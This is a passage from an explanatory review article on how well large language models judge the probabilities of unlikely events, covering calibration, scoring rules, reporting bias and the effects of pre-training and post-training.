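# Can Language Models Reason Reliably About Unlikely Events and Improbable Claims?

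## What it means for a language model to judge a probability

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one piece at a time. People ask them many questions that call for a probability, such as how likely a drug is to cause a rare side effect, whether a dam will fail, or how far to trust a report of something that almost never happens. The right answer is often a very small number. Researchers disagree about how well current models judge these probabilities and why they make errors. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure, because there are three ways to get a probability from a model.

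A researcher can use a language model in three ways to get a probability for an event, such as an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within 100 kilometres of Lisbon in the next twelve months. The first is the **token probability**. A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researcher can ask whether the earthquake will happen, yes or no, and read off the probability of "Yes". For a longer phrase, the token probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. The second is the **stated probability**, the number the model writes, say 0.3%, when asked how likely the earthquake is. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this as a separate channel from the token probabilities. The third is the **answer frequency**, the share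 of "Yes" answers when the researcher asks the yes-or-no question many times, say a thousand.

Answer frequency is an estimate of token probability when the model answers in one token and the software draws that token directly from the model's probabilities. The two can differ more substantially when the model writes out some reasoning first, since each run may lead to a different answer, or when the software sharpens or flattens the probabilities before drawing (a setting known as temperature). The probability that the model states in its answer need not match either of them.

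### How far the readings disagree

The best-known demonstration is *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a sentence in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes one, then measured the token probabilities of the two colour words. Red should get just over 50%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Across 165,000 such problems, all twelve models did worse than a crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour. Some models favoured whichever colour the sentence named first, whatever the counts. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update by the lead author, found the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no better calibrated, but tested them only with reasoning switched off, because OpenAI does not otherwise expose token probabilities.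 The marble counts never implied a chance below about 9%, so the study did not test unlikely events.

The same models can often describe a distribution correctly even when their answers don't follow it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. Among newer models given the same target, GPT-5.4 answered A in 77% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 99% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100%. Here too, the lowest probability that any target assigned to a possible answer was 5%.

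Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested a lower probability. They told a very small open model from the Qwen family, with 1.5 billion parameters, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it for one flip. The model put 67.8% of its token probability on heads, although for five of six common types of distribution it could correctly name the type and its parameters. Naming a distribution's parameters is easier than working out the probabilities that follow from them, and when the model had to write out the probabilities of all the outcomes, it did about as badly as when it sampled outcomes.

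In these experiments, a model has to produce random outputs, which is a different task from judging how likely something is. Some uses do require randomness. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked one server 70% of the time and two others almost never. But a model that fails at this task could still judge odds well, just as a person who cannot produce a random sequence may.

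With a real forecast, the gap between the readings is even wider. If the chance of the Lisbon earthquake is 1%, the sensible answer to "Will it happen, yes or no?" is "No" every time. A token probability of 99.99% on "No", or an answer frequency of zero for "Yes", would therefore not be a sign of a mistake. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' stated probabilities with the share of "Yes" in ten yes-or-no runs, using 100 real events from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The stated probabilities were more accurate for every model. GPT-5's average squared error was 0.165 for stated probabilities and 0.239 for the share of "Yes". Ten runs can yield only multiples of 10%, which rules out a forecast of 2%. More runs would allow finer estimates, but a yes-or-no question still doesn't ask for a probability.

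Token probability is also a weak measure because it depends on the words before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of quiz questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it. The average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them. Stated probabilities also shift with the **elicitation**, meaning the wording, format, number of samples and tools used to obtain them. Still, only the stated probability is a direct answer to the question about Lisbon, so it is the natural place to look for a model's **credence**, or degree of belief, in an unlikely event.

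### Where the numbers come from

Pre-training is the first of two stages in making a model. A computer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's internal settings to give more probability to the token that actually came next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model learns a probability distribution over continuations because many continuations of a sentence can be correct. The model learns frequencies in text, such as how often people write about earthquakes in Lisbon, which is different from how often earthquakes occur there.

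Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, and reward it for replies that people prefer or that a program can check. These rewards make the favoured replies more probable, and their effect on token probabilities is large. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the pre-trained version of Qwen3-8B gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave a single digit 66%. Jang and colleagues followed another open model, OLMo-2, through post-training and found that its answers moved further from the requested distribution at each stage. The pre-trained models they tested were also unreliable, and failed outright on some target distributions. These studies do not establish how post-training affects the probabilities a model states.

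### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

A forecaster, human or machine, has good **calibration** if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the events it gives a 2% probability should happen. **Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

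Suppose 20 of 1,000 towns flood in a given year. Ann gives every town a 2% chance, which is the **base rate**, or how common floods are before anyone looks at a particular town. Ann is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't show which towns are more likely to flood. Ben gives 40% to the 20 towns that flood and 10% to the rest. Ben's ranking is flawless, but the calibration is terrible, since all the towns at 40% flood and none of the others do. Cleo gives 11% to 100 towns, 11 of which flood, and 1% to the other 900, 9 of which flood. Cleo is calibrated and also discriminates to some degree, with an AUROC of about 0.73.

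**Coherence** is agreement with the laws of probability, and one can check it before the outcome is known. The probabilities of a flood and of no flood must add up to 100%, and a flood within two years must be at least as likely as a flood within one. A forecaster who always gives 50% to a flood and 50% to no flood is coherent but badly calibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose that 1 of 100 hill towns and 3 of 100 river towns flood. A forecaster gives each of the 200 towns a 2% chance of flooding but, when asked about the chance of staying dry, gives each hill town 99% and each river town 97%. Each of these numbers matches the observed frequency, yet the two answers for each hill town add up to 101%.

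Research reviewed in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that early language models' forecasts for an event and its negation did not sum to 1. Recent models do much better, at least within a single reply. Yang and colleagues looked at sets of outcomes of which exactly one could occur, and nearly every set of forecasts summed to 1 within a small tolerance. Staying consistent across separate questions is harder. When the same team asked separately for the probability of "Yes" and of "No", combining the two answers improved calibration for four of five models, which could not have happened if the two probabilities had always summed to 1.

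### Scoring a forecast

Two formulas turn forecasts into marks. The **Brier score**, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The **log score** is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and values nearer zero are better:

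$$\text{Log} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

If a forecaster gives a flood a 2% chance and the town stays dry, the Brier score is 0.02² = 0.0004 and the log score is ln 0.98, or −0.02. If the town floods, the scores are 0.98² = 0.96 and ln 0.02, or −3.9. A forecast of 0.1% would get almost the same Brier score for that flood, 0.998, but a log score of −6.9.

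Both are **proper scoring rules**, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real credence. For the Brier score, if an event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) extends this algebra to groups of forecasts and splits the Brier score into reliability (the penalty for poor calibration), minus resolution (the credit for telling cases apart), plus uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is. For the 1,000 towns, the uncertainty term is 0.0196.

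| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% for every town | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | −0.098 |
| Ben | 40% for towns that flood, 10% for the rest | 0.0170 | 0.0196 | 0.0170 | −0.122 |
| Cleo | 11% for 100 towns, 1% for 900 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | −0.085 |
| Dan | 0% for every town | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0200 | minus infinity |

Ben has the best Brier score, because his perfect ranking outweighs his bad calibration, but he comes third on the log score. Dan, who calls floods impossible, is only 0.0004 behind Ann on the Brier score but has the worst possible log score.

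The Brier score barely changes with errors among very small probabilities. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected score by 0.00008, about a thirtieth of the penalty for forecasting 55% on a fair coin, and detecting a difference that small takes a great many cases. Such errors are easier to see in **log-odds**, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where the step from 1% to 0.1% is more than ten times as large as the step from 50% to 55%.

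Words such as "unlikely" are too imprecise for this report. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models assigned a higher number to the same probability word when it accompanied a statement they otherwise rated as true. From here on, an **unlikely event** is one with a probability below about 5%, and the **tail** is the range below about 1% or above about 99%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) addresses a different problem, estimating how often a model itself produces some rare output.

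### Three explanations for the errors

There are three competing explanations for why models fall short on unlikely events. The first is that the problem comes from how developers build models and train them on text, because a system that learns which words tend to follow which has no dependable way to learn how often things happen in the world. The second is that models already have much of the needed knowledge, but fixable faults in training and questioning distort it in their answers. The third is that the events themselves are too rare for any forecaster, human or machine, to learn from or be checked against.

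## The case that the way models are built and trained stands in the way

People who blame the way developers build and train models may be making one of two claims. The stronger claim is that no system that learns from text could, even in principle, judge unlikely events well. The weaker claim is that such a system could exist, but training a model to predict the next token does not produce it. If the weaker claim is right, developers could solve the problem by training models differently. The case consists of four arguments, which support the weaker claim but do little to support the stronger one.

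### Text frequency is not event frequency

People do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen, so a model that judges how common events are by how often they are mentioned will get the rates wrong. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch **reporting bias**. They compared American travel statistics for 2006 with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text.

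| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Planes account for 0.002% of these crashes and 23% of the mentions. The comparison is rough because web text also covers crashes from other years, other countries and films, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the same text, "murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed".

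Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that writers leave out what readers can assume and dwell on what readers care about. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to get an event written about. A scratch on the left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone reports one. If so, models' errors should depend on how newsworthy an event is. Models should overestimate the probability of plane crashes and murders, and underestimate the probability of rare events that interest nobody, such as a harmless side effect of a drug.

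Early models matched the first half of that prediction. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ..." with how often people do these things in a lifetime. The models exaggerated rare events such as dying, even beyond their share of the text. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, where 0 means identical, raw word counts were 2.94 away from the real frequencies, RoBERTa was 3.08 away, and BERT and GPT-2 were both 3.77 away. But Shwartz and Choi warn that these token probabilities do not represent frequencies. A model that gives "breathing" a low score after "The person is" may be predicting the sentence correctly, because people seldom write it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also offers reporting bias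 as a reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

The best reply is that text contains more than mentions of events. Accident statistics, insurance tables and drug leaflets give the rates outright. Text also conveys ordinary facts indirectly: Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Larger models seem to make some use of such information. When asked for the typical colours of objects, the models in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) exaggerated the bias in their text by 5% to 6%. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested models such as PaLM and GPT-3 in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

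Colour may be an easy case, though. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, notes that black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, so a model can apply what it learns from one to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model has to learn them separately. The rates of unlikely events are probably more like the second case, since knowing how often planes crash is little help in estimating how often dams fail.

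Reporting bias makes it impossible in principle to learn an event's rate from text only if people describe the event selectively and nobody counts it. In that case, two worlds with different rates could produce the same text. If someone has published the rate, a model can learn it, and the only remaining problem is that next-token training doesn't make the model rely on the statistic over the headlines.

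### Models learn rare sentences badly

Even perfectly representative text would be of limited use if models learned its rarer parts badly. Pre-training evaluates a model's predictions with a form of the log score. Because that score is proper, a model with unlimited data and capacity would score best by matching the true distribution of the text. But real training data is finite, and most possible sentences never appear in it. Each rare sentence also contributes almost nothing to the average score, so an error on any one of them barely changes that average.

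Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes this hard to test. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round the problem by making artificial languages. They trained a model of the GPT-2 type on 1.5 million sentences from the web and then treated that model's output as the language, so that they could compute the exact probability of every sentence in it. Next they drew a million sentences from the language and trained new models on them, some of the GPT-2 type and one of an older design called an LSTM. Finally they drew 500,000 further sentences and measured the error on each sentence $x$:

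$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

An error of 0 is perfect. With natural logarithms, an error of −1 means the model gives the sentence only 37% of its true probability.

LeBrun and colleagues found that the new models gave most of the sentences too little probability, especially the rarer ones. After about five passes through its training sentences, one model had learned their probabilities almost perfectly, but it still underestimated those of sentences it had not seen. The missing probability had gone to nonsensical sequences. The model gave too much probability to sentences the researchers had garbled by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

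These were small models trained on little data by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial languages may have less structure than real ones. A more basic objection is that a rare sentence need not describe an unlikely event. In their main artificial language, the sentence "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million. Any particular sentence is improbable because there are so many others, and its probability also depends on its wording. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that in every pre-trained model it tested, sentences became less probable as their words became rarer. "A sloop foundered" is less probable than "A boat sank", even when both describe the same accident.

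The argument is therefore most relevant to researchers who estimate an event's probability from the probability a model assigns to a sentence describing it. If it is right, these estimates will be too low for rare but sensible outcomes and too high for senseless ones. It gives no clear prediction about probabilities that a model states in its output, because "0.1%" is common text however rare the event is. It also doesn't show that the distortion is unavoidable in principle, since the ideal solution to the training problem doesn't have it. The experiment shows that actual training stopped short of that solution.

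### Models do worse when the right answer is improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that next-token prediction, also known as autoregression, leaves traces in everything a model does. They start from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The last term is how common the output is as a piece of text. It should make no difference in a task such as decoding a cipher, where only one output fits the input. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will treat several outputs as possible, and the last term favours the most common one. Suppose the correct decoding of a message ends "a bridge of their owl", and the model scores "owl" as fitting the code 50 times better than "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more common in that position, the model will still favour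 "own" by 20 to 1. GPT-4 did make this mistake, and also turned "otters" into "others".

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the effects were large. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, and 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When it reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

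Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, the accuracies were 82% and 80%. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models cannot produce them. Most of their tests did not prompt the model to reason step by step.

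Models that reason before answering have done much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. Some gaps that seemed to have closed reappeared in harder versions of the tasks. *CipherBank* (2025) used a different set of ciphers and found that the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the original text without getting it exactly right.

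Reasoning models have since advanced considerably. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. GPT-4's error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, although a weaker form of the same bias could remain.

Such a bias could affect probability judgements in two ways. If the right answer is 0.037%, a model may drift towards a number that people write more often, such as 0.05% or 1%. And if a report is surprising but true, the model may read it as a more familiar claim that it resembles. Neither would always be a mistake, because under Bayes' rule it is right to lean towards the common reading when the evidence is ambiguous, as readers do when they spot a typing error. But the model starts from how common a piece of text is, when it should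 start from how common the event is.

McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run computer code, whose results do not depend on how often people write the answer. This works for calculations, but a model still has to choose what to calculate. The argument as a whole is about habits that models learn from one kind of training, and o1-preview's results show that further training can weaken those habits.

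### It is unclear that a model has credences

A further, philosophical objection is that a model may have no credences to get right. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model that has only been pre-trained generally has none. Their premise is that a false belief is defective, whereas a person who imagines being a head chef makes no mistake by not being one. The internal states of a pre-trained model only need to help predict text, so a false state that predicts text well has no defect. This holds even if the model contains a detailed representation of the world, because a simpler and less accurate one might predict the text better.

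If a model has no beliefs, it has no credences either, and there is no obvious reason why its probabilities should be coherent. The text it learns from is full of contradictions, so a model that learned it faithfully could assign a probability above 50% to both a claim and its negation.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, offers a related calculation. In the example, a body of text comes from two equally large groups of writers, one of which always writes that a certain dam is safe and the other that it is not. The first group writes 80% of the formal text and the second 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "safe" a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is casual. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, but the way a user phrases a question is not evidence about whether the dam is safe. Someone who could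 bet against both answers would make a profit of 60 cents on a one-dollar stake, whatever the state of the dam. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

Dragonevskiy blames the training objective, which never compares a model's answers to the same question in different contexts. When Dragonevskiy trained small models with a penalty for inconsistent answers, the guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold. Half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers, but adding a calibration term prevented this.

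Hofweber and colleagues do not extend their doubt to every model. If developers reward a model for truthful answers in post-training, its internal states acquire truth as a standard and may count as beliefs. To measure the credence of such a model in a claim $p$, they would ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and compare the total token probability of all the ways of agreeing, $as(p)$, with that of all the ways of disagreeing, $ds(p)$:

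$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model has a 0.2% probability of agreeing with a claim, a 79.8% probability of disagreeing and a 20% probability of answering evasively, its credence in the claim is 0.25%. This definition is awkward for unlikely events, because a model that puts the chance of the Lisbon earthquake at 1% should still answer "No". Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a credence of 1% from a belief that the chance is 1%, and the probability a model states is closer to a belief about the chance.

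The strongest reply to the argument is that people can judge a model's forecasts without settling these questions. An engineer's formula for flood risk has no beliefs, but anyone can check its results against the floods that occur. The case for coherence doesn't depend on having a mind either. Hofweber and colleagues cite a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better Brier score however things turn out. If a forecaster gives a town a 2% chance of flooding and a 99% chance of staying dry, changing these to 1.5% and 98.5% reduces the sum of the two squared errors by 0.00005 whether the town floods or not. They use the proof to argue that models trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent, but the arithmetic works for any numbers that people use as forecasts.

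If the argument is right, models with only pre-training will be about as incoherent as their training text, and training for truthfulness should make them more coherent. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work in which a model's internal probabilities did vary with the amount of contradiction in its training data. But post-training does not guarantee coherence. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4's stated probabilities broke simple rules, such as $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$, though they warn that such failures may come from the wording of the questions rather than a lack of ability. Since the doubt is about a particular stage of training, it gives no reason to think that a model could never have credences.

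### Why a calibrated model must invent some facts

A theorem that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 comes closest to showing that something is impossible in principle. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. Roughly, they proved that a calibrated model will invent such facts at a rate at least close to the share of facts in its training text that appear there exactly once. Calibrated here means that the model produces statements about as often as they occur in the source of its training text, so the term applies to the model's token probabilities, not the probabilities it states in words.

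Suppose the training text consists of 1,000 true sentences about what particular people ate for lunch on particular days, and 200 of them report a lunch that no other sentence mentions. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next sentence from the same source reports a new lunch is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches that are not in its training text. But nothing in that text shows which of 50 possible dishes Lena ate on Tuesday. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the dishes, only one fiftieth of that 20% goes to true statements, and about 19.6% of the sentences it writes will be false.

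As Dragonevskiy notes, this limit holds whatever the training objective, so it is not evidence against next-token prediction in particular. It applies to models that must answer. A model can avoid inventing lunches by saying that it does not know, but its output will then no longer match the text it learned from.

The theorem also reveals little about unlikely events, because a fact that is rare in text need not be a rare event. Lena's soup was an ordinary lunch that nobody wrote about, while many people have written about the sinking of the Titanic, an extraordinary event. A model asked how likely it is that Lena had soup can answer 2%, which is well calibrated and requires no made-up facts. The danger arises when a small probability depends on an obscure fact, such as how many dams of a certain type have failed. A model that has to supply that number may make one up, and any failure rate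 it calculates from it will be wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

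## The case that training and questioning are at fault

Supporters of the opposing view agree that models often give bad probabilities but deny that learning from text is the reason. They argue that pre-training rewards calibrated predictions, and that researchers found pre-trained models to be well calibrated in tests. They say post-training then damaged the calibration, but the underlying ability remains, even when poor questions fail to elicit it.

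### Why pre-training should produce calibration

If a model's answers are right only 60% of the time when it gives them a probability of 70%, lowering those probabilities to 60% would reduce its average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) from 0.696 to 0.673. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a model is calibrated about its top answers exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that pre-training finds any such correction that is easy to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues similarly that if multiplying all probabilities above a certain threshold by the same factor would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached even a local optimum. This argument covers only a single threshold, so it does not rule out errors elsewhere.

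The incentive is much weaker for very unlikely events. Assigning a probability of 0.2% to an event whose true probability is 0.1% raises the expected log loss by only 0.0003, about a seventieth of the increase from the 70% error above.

Log loss also rewards agreement with the text, and *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that this kind of likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It proposes asking a model to answer from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. Nakkiran and colleagues accept a related limit, since they expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and not necessarily on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The text is usually right about most quiz questions, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as being right. It is a less reliable guide to how often planes crash, because of reporting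 bias.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The classic evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers gave pre-trained models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and even on TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely.

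These tests provide little evidence about unlikely events. The summary measure of calibration used only the model's top choice, which normally has a probability of at least 25% on a four-option question. In a true-or-false version that came closer to testing low probabilities, the largest model was "very well-calibrated except near the tails, where it is overconfident".

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on models post-trained to be helpful and harmless. The models' calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three different sets of questions. On a question with two options, this temperature divides the log-odds by 2.5, so 99.9% becomes about 94% and 0.1% becomes about 6%. If changing the temperature alone can correct most of the miscalibration, post-training must have pushed the probabilities towards the extremes in a fairly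 regular way without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment can correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known illustration, a pair of plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. Both cover part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the model's token probabilities closely matched how often each option was correct, but the match was significantly worse afterwards. The two versions still did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so the model seems to have lost calibration without losing knowledge. The plots include the low probabilities given to wrong options, but in bins too wide to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

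### Calibration over meanings

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, but an open question can be answered correctly in many wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, for example, and a model could be calibrated about tokens without being calibrated about meanings. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

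| Model | Answers directly | Reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | Nearly always well calibrated, whatever its size | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Their explanation is that a model can correct its confidence during pre-training only if it can tell, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. A model can do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer takes a long calculation. On school problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many attempts reached a different one, so the share of attempts that gave the most common answer understated how reliable it was.

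Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and one further trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a third version also trained on people's preferences. Imitation training uses log loss and preference training does not, so the comparison suggests that the worse calibration comes from the reward and not from post-training in general. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) fits that reading, since it found that calibration in models that handle both images and text improved after fine-tuning more often than it got worse.

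This is good evidence against the claim that models trained on text can learn only about wording. But it covers only the frequency of the most common answer, so unlikely answers are again untested. An answer with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 78% of samples of 50. The study also left out stated probabilities.

### What rewarding correct answers does

Developers train reasoning models largely by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding the correct ones. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains why this can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%. A model that gives each answer at those rates will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers A will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours always answering A. It also encourages guessing,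 because a wrong answer earns no less than admitting ignorance.

A model that always answers A could still state that A has a 60% chance of being right, but nothing in the reward encourages it to. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward", so developers have to train for it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training with a correctness reward makes models much too confident in wrong answers.

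Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and calibration conflict. Ma and colleagues argue that the changes to a model that most improve one can worsen the other. They trained the two separately, which preserved accuracy and greatly reduced overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trained answers alongside a confidence score based on the relative probability of two reserved tokens, and both accuracy and calibration improved in mathematics and programming. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training a model so that its sampled answers agree with one another more when they are correct. Any conflict therefore seems to arise from how developers combine the two goals, and improving one need not worsen the other in the finished model.

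*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models state a narrow range of confidence levels, which limits what later training can teach them. This further obstacle may matter more for unlikely events, since a model that almost always states 90% or more will rarely produce a 2% for the training to reward, let alone a 0.1%. Teaching models to use a wider range before that training improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. However, all these methods deal with a model's confidence in its own answers, and a model can do well on such tests without distinguishing 1% from 0.1%.

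### Hidden by the question

Even if post-training leaves a model's knowledge intact, a poor question may fail to bring it out. *Evaluating and enhancing probabilistic reasoning in language models* (Liu and McDuff, 2024) tested how well Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models estimated percentiles, drew samples and calculated probabilities for various distributions. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved performance by 59% on percentiles and 70% on probabilities. Real-world context, such as where and when the data came from, also helped. Liu and McDuff suggest that the models could draw on relevant knowledge they already had. That plausibly explains the gains from context, but the solved examples also gave the models new information about the distribution, and the models interpolated between those examples.

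Another of their techniques was to tell the models to treat quantities such as income and rainfall as normally distributed. This improved the models' answers, even though these quantities are not normally distributed. Under a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. Incomes and rainfall that far above average are much more common, so an approximation that helps for common values could produce enormous errors for unlikely ones.

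### Scientist AI

The most developed version of this view is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The design's main purpose is safety. LawZero wants a system that predicts what will happen without having goals of its own, and such a system would need trustworthy probabilities.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the ideal that the system should approximate. Given data $D$, the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is an average over all possible theories $T$, each weighted by its **posterior probability**, meaning its probability in light of the data:

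$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

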